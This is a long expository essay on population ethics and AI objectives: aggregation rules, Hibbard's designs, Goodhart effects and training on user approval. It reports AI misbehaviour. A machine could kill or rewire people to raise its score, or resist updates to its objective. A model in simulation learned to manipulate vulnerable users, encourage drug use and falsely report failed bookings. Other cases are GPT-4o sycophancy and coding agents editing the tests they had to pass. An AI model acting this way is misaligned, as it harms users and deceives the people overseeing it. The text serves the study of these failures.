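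The step from world 4 to world 5 is more complicated. If we reject the Repugnant Conclusion, some group of people at 9 is at least as good as any crowd at 0.4. Let the people at 9 in world 4 be that group. A crowd with everyone at 0.4 is at least as good as world 5, which is unequal and has a lower average. The group on its own is therefore at least as good as world 5.

Suppose world 4 were worse than world 5. World 4 would then also be worse than the group on its own, so adding its people at 0.4 would be bad. By the addition condition, adding the larger crowd at 0.3 would be at least as bad, so world 5 could not be better than world 4, which contradicts the assumption.

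But everyone in world 5 scores at least 0.3, and everyone in world 1 scores 0.2. World 5 is therefore better by dominance, even though the earlier steps imply that world 1 is at least as good.

Each rule conflicts with at least one of these intuitions. The total rule implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The average rule, Ng's compromise and critical-level rules imply the Sadistic Conclusion, and Sider's rule implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Maximin avoids all three but violates the priority condition, because it ranks giving everyone a life barely worth living above letting one person fall slightly below zero, however many others would thrive. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) describes choosing a theory as choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

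One response is to leave some populations unranked. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga examine theories that replace the critical level with a range. Adding someone whose welfare falls within that range may make the world neither better nor worse, nor leave it equally good. Arrhenius doubts that a theory based only on welfare can justify this if it also holds that people's welfare is comparable. Unranked populations raise the same problem for designers as Sen's unranked policies, since the machine needs some other instruction for choosing between them.

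The theorem also applies to rankings that a machine learns. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) points out that training on human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking of outcomes. The people giving feedback share the conflicting intuitions, which will affect their choices between pairs of outcomes. Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead.

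### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The theorem can also be an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion if the other conditions seem harder to reject. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) argues that several lines of reasoning support the conclusion, while opposition to it rests only on intuition.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers take a more limited position. They agree that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the conclusion gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also agree that a theory's other properties matter and may decide whether it is adequate. They don't endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism.

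The signatories disagree about why. Some think the intuition is unreliable because people can't grasp very large numbers or see how many small benefits add up. People may also imagine themselves in each population, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context.

Some signatories also argue that average utilitarianism has similar implications when one adds people to a population that the choice doesn't affect, such as everyone who has already died. Suppose 1,000 people lived in the past, with an average score of 0. Adding ten people at 9 raises the average over everyone who ever lives to 0.089, while adding a million people at 0.1 raises it to 0.0999, so the average rule prefers the million people with poor lives.

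Parfit himself changed his mind late in his career. He called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves another theorem that replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a weaker condition he finds more convincing.

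One reason in the joint statement is also less reassuring when a superintelligence is making the choices. Some signatories argue that the huge population might never be possible, so a theory could imply the conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice. That is plausible for governments choosing between ordinary policies, but a superintelligence might be able to create far larger populations. Even with limited resources, the total rule lowers scores from 6.9 to 1 under the log formula.

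### Counting people after death

In his undated slide *What is This Thing Called Love?*, Hibbard says that a machine should not have "a single value for average human happiness", because that would reinforce killing unhappy people. He compares the machine to a mother who values every child, but gives no formula for valuing people this way.

In 2005 Hibbard proposed, more specifically, that the machine continue to count people after death, at "the maximal unhappy value". He was concerned that it might otherwise cause the deaths of people whose illnesses made them inconsolably unhappy. The table shows how this and other ways of counting Chen would affect the scores under P.

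| Chen's status | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, scoring 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Dead and no longer counted | 8 | 7 |
| Dead and counted as 0 | 5.33 | 0 |
| Dead and counted at his last score of 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Dead and counted as 5 | 7 | 5 |

Counting Chen as 0 after his death removes the gain from killing him. If he is counted at his last score instead, his death does not lower the objective, and it frees his resources for other people. The machine would also have a reason to kill Ana while she was at 9 if it expected her to become less happy later, because her death would keep her score at 9.

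Treating death as the worst possible state would lead a machine to keep people alive in agony, because any score above the worst is better than death. Suppose the scale runs from −100 to 10, and an incurable patient at −90 begs to die. Letting the patient die would lower their score from −90 to −100, so the machine would use resources to prolong their suffering. Hibbard acknowledged that euthanasia is politically contested and thought a political process would have to settle such values.

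His later design handles some of these cases better. The agent consults people's values at a particular time and assigns a value of 0 to anyone who is dead at that time. That time is normally the present, when the patient is still alive and can rate a peaceful death above years of agony. But someone who is temporarily depressed might also rate their own death too highly, and the agent might act on that rating.

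Hibbard found that no way of counting a dying person works well under maximin. When the worst-off person's death is unavoidable, counting them as 0 or at their last score makes the minimum difficult or impossible to raise, so the machine may have no reason to help anyone else. Dropping them from the calculation or assigning them a higher value may give the machine a reason to cause their death.

An average does better because Ana's and Ben's scores still affect it after Chen dies and counts as 0, so the machine still has a reason to help them.

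### Counting only the people alive today

Counting the dead doesn't stop an agent from creating people who are easy to satisfy. Hibbard's fixed list of people removes that incentive, because the agent's objective doesn't directly count anyone it adds. With 1,000 people on the list and enough resources to keep a million at subsistence, the agent would have no reason to create another 367,000.

This may seem to fit the common intuition that creating people is neutral in itself if it doesn't benefit anyone already alive. Broome (1996) describes this view in *The Welfare Economics of Population* and examines how difficult it is to build into a coherent theory. Suppose creating Dev with a score of 5 is exactly as good as not creating him, and so is creating him with a score of 8. Then 5 and 8 are equally good scores for Dev to have, which is absurd if he will exist either way.

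A fixed list leads to this absurdity because it gives Dev's score no weight. If one policy gave everyone on the list a score of 9 but left their grandchildren in misery, and another gave the list 8.9 and their grandchildren wonderful lives, a machine that counted only the listed people's feelings would choose the first. They might be upset about their grandchildren, but the machine could lie to them or delay the misery until they had died. Eckersley warns that pooling only existing people's preferences could produce a "dictatorship of the present".

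The unborn would also compete with people on the list for resources. In the log model, adding a person with an equal share lowers the others' total happiness by about one point. A machine that didn't count the newcomer's happiness would prevent the birth unless the birth made people on the list happier by more than a point in other ways.

Hibbard's agent uses ratings instead of feelings, which makes this less likely. People today can give a low rating to a future in which their grandchildren suffer, even if they would never find out. But the unborn then depend entirely on the concern of people alive today, who may care little about strangers born centuries from now.

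### Changing the list over time

Hibbard's agent periodically relearns people's values, and he suggests also updating the list of people whose values it learns. At each step, a consensus of the list's members would decide who counts as human. They could admit children and "new beings created by novel means" who deserve to have their values represented. But this process would also give the agent a reason to influence the members' judgement if admitting or excluding someone helped it reach its current goals.

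An update to the list can also reverse the machine's goal. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen share 100 units equally, subsistence is one unit, and each person's score is the natural logarithm of their share, so each scores 3.51. If Dev were born, he would receive an equal share, lowering the others' scores to 3.22 each, and would join the list at the next update. Before that update, the machine counts his birth as a total loss of 0.86 points and would try to prevent it. After the update, it also counts Dev's own score of 3.22, so it would protect him.

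The machine might try to stop this update, as it might with updates to people's values. It might also give the resources to Ana, Ben and Chen in a way it can't later reverse.

Removing the dead from the list causes a similar inconsistency. Hibbard notes that the machine could safely drop people who had died before it began to calculate its next action. When deciding whether to let Chen die, it would still count his death as a 0, so it would gain nothing by killing him. But after he died it would drop the 0, and its average would jump from 5.33 to 8, even though it had planned as if the 0 would remain.

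Under maximin, the change could affect what the machine does for everyone else. If Chen's death were unavoidable, the predicted minimum would be 0 whatever the machine did, so it would have no reason to save food for Ben. After Chen died and left the list, the machine would have a reason to feed Ben, but there might be no food left. Hibbard avoids this inconsistency by keeping the dead on the list at 0, but under maximin the minimum would then stay at 0 permanently.

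## Why harmless-looking rules fail under strong optimisation

The total, average, minimum and sum of square roots of people's scores mostly rank the options people usually face in the same order. Suppose a drug cures Chen's disease and raises his score from 2 to 6, while Ana stays at 9 and Ben at 7. The total rises from 18 to 22, the average from 6 to 7.3, the minimum from 2 to 6 and the sum of square roots from 7.1 to 8.1.

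Any action that helps someone, harms nobody and leaves the population unchanged raises the total, the average and the sum of square roots of people's welfare, and it can't lower the minimum. An engineer could therefore test four machines, each built to follow one of these rules, on a thousand such choices without learning which machine followed which rule.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all go the same way. Further out, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Alexander thinks people learned their moral theories from situations like the shared stretch, where the theories give nearly the same answers.

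Harder tests help, since a choice like P against Q separates the rules, but a test covers only the cases someone thought to include. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine that controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The machine agrees about the first three but values the fourth at 1. It would pass any test that left out the fourth setting, but would choose that setting when given all four.

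### What the machine can change

A powerful optimiser can change how it divides resources, how efficiently people turn resources into feeling, the signals, the number of people, and what its objective counts as a person. The table shows the best outcome under each rule for each of these changes separately.

In the first two rows, ten people share 100 units and each person's signal rises with the square root of what they receive (g = 0.5). In the last two rows, the resources are enough to keep a million people at bare subsistence, and each person's signal is the logarithm of their share, measured in multiples of subsistence.

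| What the machine can change | Total | Average | Minimum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, when Chen is ten times as efficient as the other nine | Chen gets 92% | Chen gets 92% | Chen gets 0.1% | Chen gets 34% |
| Efficiency, when surgery that multiplies one person's efficiency by ten uses 20 units | Operates on two people | Operates on two people | Operates on nobody | Operates on three people |
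| Signals, when the machine can set each of them anywhere up to 10 | Everyone at 10 | Everyone at 10 | Everyone at 10 | Everyone at 10 |
| The number of people | 368,000 people at 1 | One person at 13.8 | One person at 13.8 | 607,000 people at 0.5 |
| What counts as a person, when a program that always reports 20 needs a thousandth of one person's subsistence | A billion programs, no humans | Programs only, in any number | Programs only, in any number | A billion programs, no humans |

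Every rule in the table produces a harmful result in at least one row. Maximising the sum of square roots looks like a sensible compromise in the first row, but it leads the machine to operate on more people than maximising the total would, and to create a larger and poorer population. Two people at 0.5 add 1.41 to the sum, while one person at 1 adds 1, so the machine can raise the sum by spreading resources more thinly.

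The minimum looks safest in the second row only because the surgery uses so many resources. If each operation used fewer than 9.9 units, the machine would operate on all ten people.

### When all four rules have the same optimum

The third row is the same in every column. This holds for any numbers whenever the signals have a ceiling, the population is fixed and the machine can set the signals directly.

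Let M be the highest value a signal can take. None of the four rules gives a lower result when someone's signal rises, so no outcome can beat the one with everyone at M. No other outcome can match it either, because all four results are lower if even one person is below M.

The argument also covers many other aggregation rules, so choosing a better one doesn't help under these conditions. The machine would still hold everyone at M if designers gave Chen's points ten times the weight of Ana's, counted suffering double, or adopted Hibbard's concave average with any function f that fits his description.

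A world where everyone is at 10, the top of the scale, might be a good outcome if people got there through friendship, health and interesting work. But the objective records only their scores, so it ranks a world where electrodes in the brain keep everyone at 10 just as highly. A small difference in reliability is then enough to decide between the two. Suppose people with electrodes are at 10 for 99.9% of the time and people in the flourishing society for 98%, and both are at 5 otherwise. The averages are 9.995 and 9.9, so a superintelligence maximising the average would install the electrodes.

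Not everybody would call this a failure. Carlsmith says that some of his friends accept values that would permit repeating the best possible experience for ever, or living in a machine that simulates a good life. If the signals really measured feeling, people with those values might welcome the electrodes.

The choice of aggregation rule matters again if the machine can affect feelings only through ordinary, scarce means such as medicine and housing. Designers therefore have to decide what the machine may do to people's signals before the choice of rule makes any difference.

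### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use a thought experiment about a genie to show how much depends on the exact definition of pleasure. The genie will return in fifty years and ask for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If nobody has supplied such a set by then, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it.

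"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" calls a superintelligent machine a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. The genie has "superpower", which means that it can reshape the world by methods people wouldn't expect. It also has "literalness", which means that it recognises only precise rules and lacks the common sense people use to fill the gaps in an instruction.

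Suppose someone tells the genie to maximise human pleasure, defined by its mechanism in the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm draw on research suggesting that activity in the brain's hedonic hotspots makes a sensation pleasant by adding a "pleasure gloss" to it, and that no sensation is pleasant in itself. The genie could use drugs, surgery or tiny machines to add the maximum gloss to every sensation people have. Or it could rebuild their brains so that one easily produced experience, such as lying still on the ground, gets the maximum gloss.

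If the definition instead covers anything that works as a reward signal, including one in a computer, the genie no longer needs humans. It could fill the space around it with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal set to the highest number it can hold.

These outcomes correspond to two rows of the table. Under a definition tied to human brains, the genie can maximise the signals of a given set of people, while the looser definition lets it choose what to count. Neither outcome depends much on how the genie combines the signals.

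Satisfying people's desires instead of maximising their pleasure doesn't avoid the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that fulfilling one person's desires can thwart another's. A superintelligence could remove these conflicts by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground, which they can all do at once. Any rule the designers had chosen for settling conflicts fairly would then be irrelevant.

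In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine paralyses people's faces into smiles. In another, a machine given the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that a machine meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. The machine doesn't have to be literal-minded like the genie, because it can understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it.

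### Leaving someone out

Thought experiments can't show how general the problem is, so several researchers have looked for conditions under which pursuing an imperfect objective must end badly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a robot whose objective covers only some of the things its designer values. It proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every valued thing the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level.

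Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, observes that the omitted things could be other people's wellbeing. One of his examples, with two people in place of his happiness and beauty, shows what happens. Suppose a machine can read Ana's score, x, but not Chen's, y. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Ana and Chen both start with a score of 3. A machine that maximises x finishes with Ana at 4.25 and Chen at 0, because taking anything Chen has left raises Ana's score a little further. Their combined score falls from 6 to 4.25.

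The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* goes further. It implies that a fixed objective with something left out will eventually bring the designer's true utility below any level one cares to name. The assumptions are fairly strong:

- The true utility, the objective and the constraint are continuous, and each rises with everything it covers.
- The robot pushes its objective all the way to the highest attainable value, or upwards without limit.
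- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted thing can fall low enough.

Neth has two objections to these conditions. First, the theorem doesn't guarantee harm on a scale with a floor near where people already are. If Ana and Chen both start at 2, the machine raises their combined score from 4 to 4.25, because Chen's score can't fall below 0. Second, the theorem excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although optimisation can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

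He proposes a simpler condition. Suppose the objective omits something that is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that thing at its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the objective will then eventually make the world worse than it is now.

The condition is easy to accept for beauty or significant research, but harder to apply to people without taking sides. Someone who thinks no gain to Ana could justify leaving Chen at 0 will say the condition holds, while someone who wants to maximise the total will say it depends on how much Ana gains. Whether neglecting Chen counts as a failure therefore depends on the correct aggregation rule, which is what the designers were trying to find. Neth sets this difficulty aside by assuming that somebody has solved the problem of comparing people.

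### Counting everyone with the wrong trade-offs

An objective can fail even if it includes everybody. Cross and colleagues study objectives that rise with everything people value but trade those things off at different rates than people would. In their example, a machine runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how the two are weighted, the machine might buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

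The theorem concerns the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes in which nothing people value can improve unless something else they value gets worse. If the possible outcomes are bounded, every point on the frontier is the only maximum of some objective that rises with everything people value. Maximising such an objective can therefore produce the worst outcome on the frontier.

This result also applies to aggregation rules if we replace meals and satisfaction with people's scores. In the example with Ana and Chen, maximising an equally weighted total brings both to 3.32. If each of Ana's points counts for 19 or more of Chen's, the weighted total is highest with Ana at 4.25 and Chen at 0, the same outcome as if the machine couldn't read him at all.

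The theorem guarantees that the machine reaches the frontier, so it won't harm Chen without benefiting somebody else. It also shows that disastrous objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues say nothing about how likely training is to produce one. They expect that under strict enough checks, the most natural objectives would be well aligned.

A related mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end. People value smiles and calm partly because these help them make friends and get things done. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the objective includes a small reward for reaching a means. The policy with the highest average reward stays at the means and never reaches the end goal.

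### How large the errors can get

The measurements can also be wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured score of an action as

U = V + X

where V is its true value and X is the error. They ask what happens to V when a machine accepts only actions whose measured score is above some threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

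Whether strong optimisation increases the true value, V, depends on how often the error, X, is extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of it exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows. If X is heavy-tailed and very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, the expected value of V falls back to what an action chosen at random would give. If extreme errors are rare enough and V has no upper limit, the expected value of V keeps rising as optimisation gets stronger. Both results assume that X is independent of V.

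Suppose a machine scores a million actions, where each score is the action's true value plus an error, and picks the highest-scoring one. The true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same curve, the chosen action has a true value of about 3.4 on average. If the errors follow a heavy-tailed curve (a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the winning score is typically above 100, but nearly all of it is error, and the action's true value averages about 0.03.

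Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which learn from people's judgements to score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but the researchers also think errors and true values are probably not independent in practice.

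If the measure's error is not independent of the true value, optimising the measure can push the true value below average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, and maximising the measure drives the true value to its minimum. A sedative that left people too numb to report any distress would be a similar case, because their reports would become less accurate as the numbness increased.

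Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure. On a scale that stops at 10, no error can push a reading to 100. But an action with a true value of 2 and an error of 8 then ties at the maximum score with one that really is worth 10, so the machine again has no reason to prefer the action that helps people.

### How much designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about the designers' preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable machine to pursue. The amount grows as good outcomes become rarer. It also grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, because the designers then have to identify many alternatives. They argue that the amount is impractically large for a complex task.

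Choosing one of four aggregation rules supplies two bits of information. The rest of the information has to come from the definitions of the signals and of the people who have them.

The calculation assumes that the objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes. It also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this last assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work. A machine that could infer from a few examples that people dislike being paralysed in any position would need far less information.

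They also prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective that contains very little information can do better than having no useful machine, provided designers limit how hard the machine pursues it. A total of people's feelings might therefore be a useful objective for a weak system that could only adjust bus timetables.

### Whether averaging removes the errors

Hibbard hoped that averaging over many people would filter out inconsistencies in how each person rates the future. This works for errors that are independent from person to person. If each rating has a typical error of 2 points, the average over eight billion people is off by about 0.00002 points.

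Errors that people share don't cancel. If each error has standard deviation σ and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term approaches zero as the number of people, n, grows, but the first stays the same. With σ at 2 and a correlation of 0.1, the average is still typically off by 0.63 points however large n gets.

An optimiser makes this worse because it searches for the actions with the highest average reading. Suppose better hospitals would raise the true average to 7, while a drug would lower it to 5 but make everyone's reading 3 points too high, for an average reading of 8. With four people and independent errors of 2 points in each reading, the optimiser would choose the hospitals about 24% of the time, because the errors would sometimes give the hospitals the higher average reading. With eight billion people,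 the random errors would average out, and it would choose the drug practically every time.

Shared errors are likely in Hibbard's design because all his simulated people come from one learned model, and a flaw in that model can affect everyone's ratings. If one of them misses a problem on a short visit to the future, most of the others will probably miss it too.

His preferred rule weakens the filter further, because it applies a concave function to each rating before averaging. Suppose the function is the square root and Chen's true score is 4, but his sensor is equally likely to read 1 or 7. The readings average 4, but their square roots average 1.82, the same as an accurate reading of 3.3 would give. An accurate reading of 4 would give 2. Adding more people like Chen doesn't remove this shortfall. The machine could raise its score by giving him a better sensor without making him any happier.

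A filter that accepts only actions scoring above a threshold can fail even when errors in the score average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which actions of middling value have large errors in both directions, while very good and very bad actions have none. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the accepted actions are middling ones with large positive errors, and the expected true value of the accepted actions falls to the average.

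### What the replies leave open

Many researchers doubt that small mistakes in an objective lead to disaster. A system that has learned about happiness from millions of examples may have a concept robust enough to exclude paralysed smiles and programs that report 20. Carlsmith says the general argument that value is fragile isn't airtight. He cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that the usual examples involve rather specific changes, such as removing boredom or consciousness. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives have been benign. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that misalignment in a weak sense isn't enough for catastrophe. The system would have to see far less wrong with disempowering humanity than it should, and a slightly inaccurate concept of happiness doesn't imply that.

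This reply is strongest against the bottom row of the table. It is much weaker against the rows on resources, efficiency and the number of people, which already assume that the machine measures feelings perfectly. The machine could use a flawless concept of happiness to work out how happy Ana and Chen are under each policy, but not to decide whether her loss outweighs his gain, or whether 368,000 people at 1 are better than a thousand at 6.9.

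Others doubt that an AI would maximise anything so single-mindedly. Neth mentions that philosophers dispute whether utility maximisation is a good model of AI systems. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic claim that the most advanced systems will fail unpredictably, not by coherently pursuing the wrong goal. That would make a billion identical programs an unlikely outcome, but Kinne thinks the claim deserves closer scrutiny before it influences policy.

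A system's rule matters even if the system doesn't reach the optimum. If it starts from equal shares and moves 10 of the 100 units to Chen, he has 20 units, everyone else's signal falls from 6.3 to 6.0, and the total rises from 120 to 143. Weak optimisation of the total favours the same person as strong optimisation, but to a lesser degree. A system that behaves unpredictably might avoid the extremes, but it would also treat people in similar positions differently for no reason.

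The Golem Genie's literalness is the most dated part of the story. Someone who asks a current language model how to make a town happier will probably get suggestions about parks and loneliness rather than electrodes. A system can understand an instruction and still not act on it as intended, and Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests they were supposed to pass. Still, a system that fills the gaps in an instruction as people would is much safer than one that can't.

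People fill those gaps in much the same way on ordinary choices, where the rules agree anyway, but differently at the extremes. Carlsmith observes that classical and negative utilitarians have very similar minds and often belong to the same social circles, yet with unlimited power the first would aim for bliss and the second for nothingness. An assistant choosing between P and Q for Ana alone could ask her which she wanted. A superintelligence choosing for everyone could ask them all, but it would then need a rule for combining their answers.

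## What happens when systems are trained on users' approval

AI companies already collect and combine the opinions of millions of people, but only about whether a chatbot's reply was good. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and some companies have trained later versions to earn more approval. Nobody has built a machine that maximises measured happiness, so this is the closest existing case of combining many people's satisfaction into one training objective.

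### From a click to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot using the heart emoji that users can add to its replies. The researchers labelled a million replies from real conversations 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model on these labels to predict how likely a reply is to get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each of many messages, the reward model scored them alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like the best one. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

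The reward model pools users' reactions into one score, which estimates the share of users who would add a heart to a given reply. The score is an average over everyone who might have had that conversation, but it doesn't weight them equally. Users add hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often when they are treating the chatbot as a companion or asking for help with personal writing. As with pooled brain recordings, people who supply more examples count for more, and someone who never adds a heart contributes only zeros, however pleased they are.

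Han and colleagues tested the three versions on real users. The version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, or about 2,080 more per 100,000. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations, sometimes by repeatedly saying goodbye to someone who was still typing.

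### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of the chatbot's memory of users, fresher data, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't.

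*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI itself said that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the model.

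The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in both training and the trial. A larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, it lists the ratings as only one of several likely contributors, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy they caused.

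### Manipulating two users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings by simulating the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

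The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some wanted to talk through a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Others wanted advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, help booking a trip, or answers to political questions. In the first set of experiments, all the users' ratings rewarded bad behaviour. The model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and agree with extreme political views. It also learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking system had failed.

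Most people wouldn't approve of a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations reward this. The background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to identify them and encourage them to take drugs, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The model could still identify them when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

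A simplified example with 100 users shows why training favours this. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from each of the 98 | Rating from each of the 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone to take drugs | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Encourages only the 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If the chatbot had to give everyone the same reply, maximising the average rating would protect the two vulnerable users, because the other 98 would reject the encouragement. Once it can tell users apart, it can encourage only those two, and neither disapproves. Maximin also favours the manipulation, because encouraging the two users raises the lowest rating from 0 to 1.

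The immediate problem is the measurement, because the two users approve of advice that harms them. Suppose the designers could measure everyone's true wellbeing instead. With sound advice, the other 98 users score 7 and the two score 6. Encouragement would lower the two users' scores to 1 and benefit nobody, so a machine that maximised the average true score wouldn't give it.

But averaging can still hide the harm from the people who decide whether to release a model, even if the scores measure wellbeing accurately. Suppose an update makes the chatbot encourage the two users to take drugs but also improves its replies to the other 98, whose scores rise to 7.2. The average rises from 6.98 to 7.08, and a company that looked only at the average would release the update. To notice the harm, it would have to check the lowest scores or the change in each person's score.

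Standard tests miss the harm for much the same reason. Williams and colleagues ran the model trained with 2% vulnerable users through published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and it scored no worse than the original model. Adding safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

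These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example because the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 such cases daily, with hardly any effect on its average rating.

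In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that real people sometimes reward the kind of reply that Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded. It doesn't show that Anthropic's training taught Claude to target vulnerable people, and most of the people in those higher-risk conversations may have come to no harm.

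### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

Experiments can measure both how much people like flattering replies and how those replies affect them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the largest, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. In these live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

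Some of those people may have been in the right. But in the experiments with imagined disputes, online readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. Willingness to make amends fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. The studies compared agreement with disapproval, so they don't show how either compares with a neutral reply.

The harm in these cases may fall on someone who never rates the chatbot. Suppose Ana asks it about a quarrel with Ben. It tells her she was right, which raises her wellbeing by one point, so she doesn't apologise, which lowers Ben's by two. Ana's thumbs-up records only her gain. Even a perfect measurement of every user's feelings would miss Ben's loss if he didn't use the chatbot.

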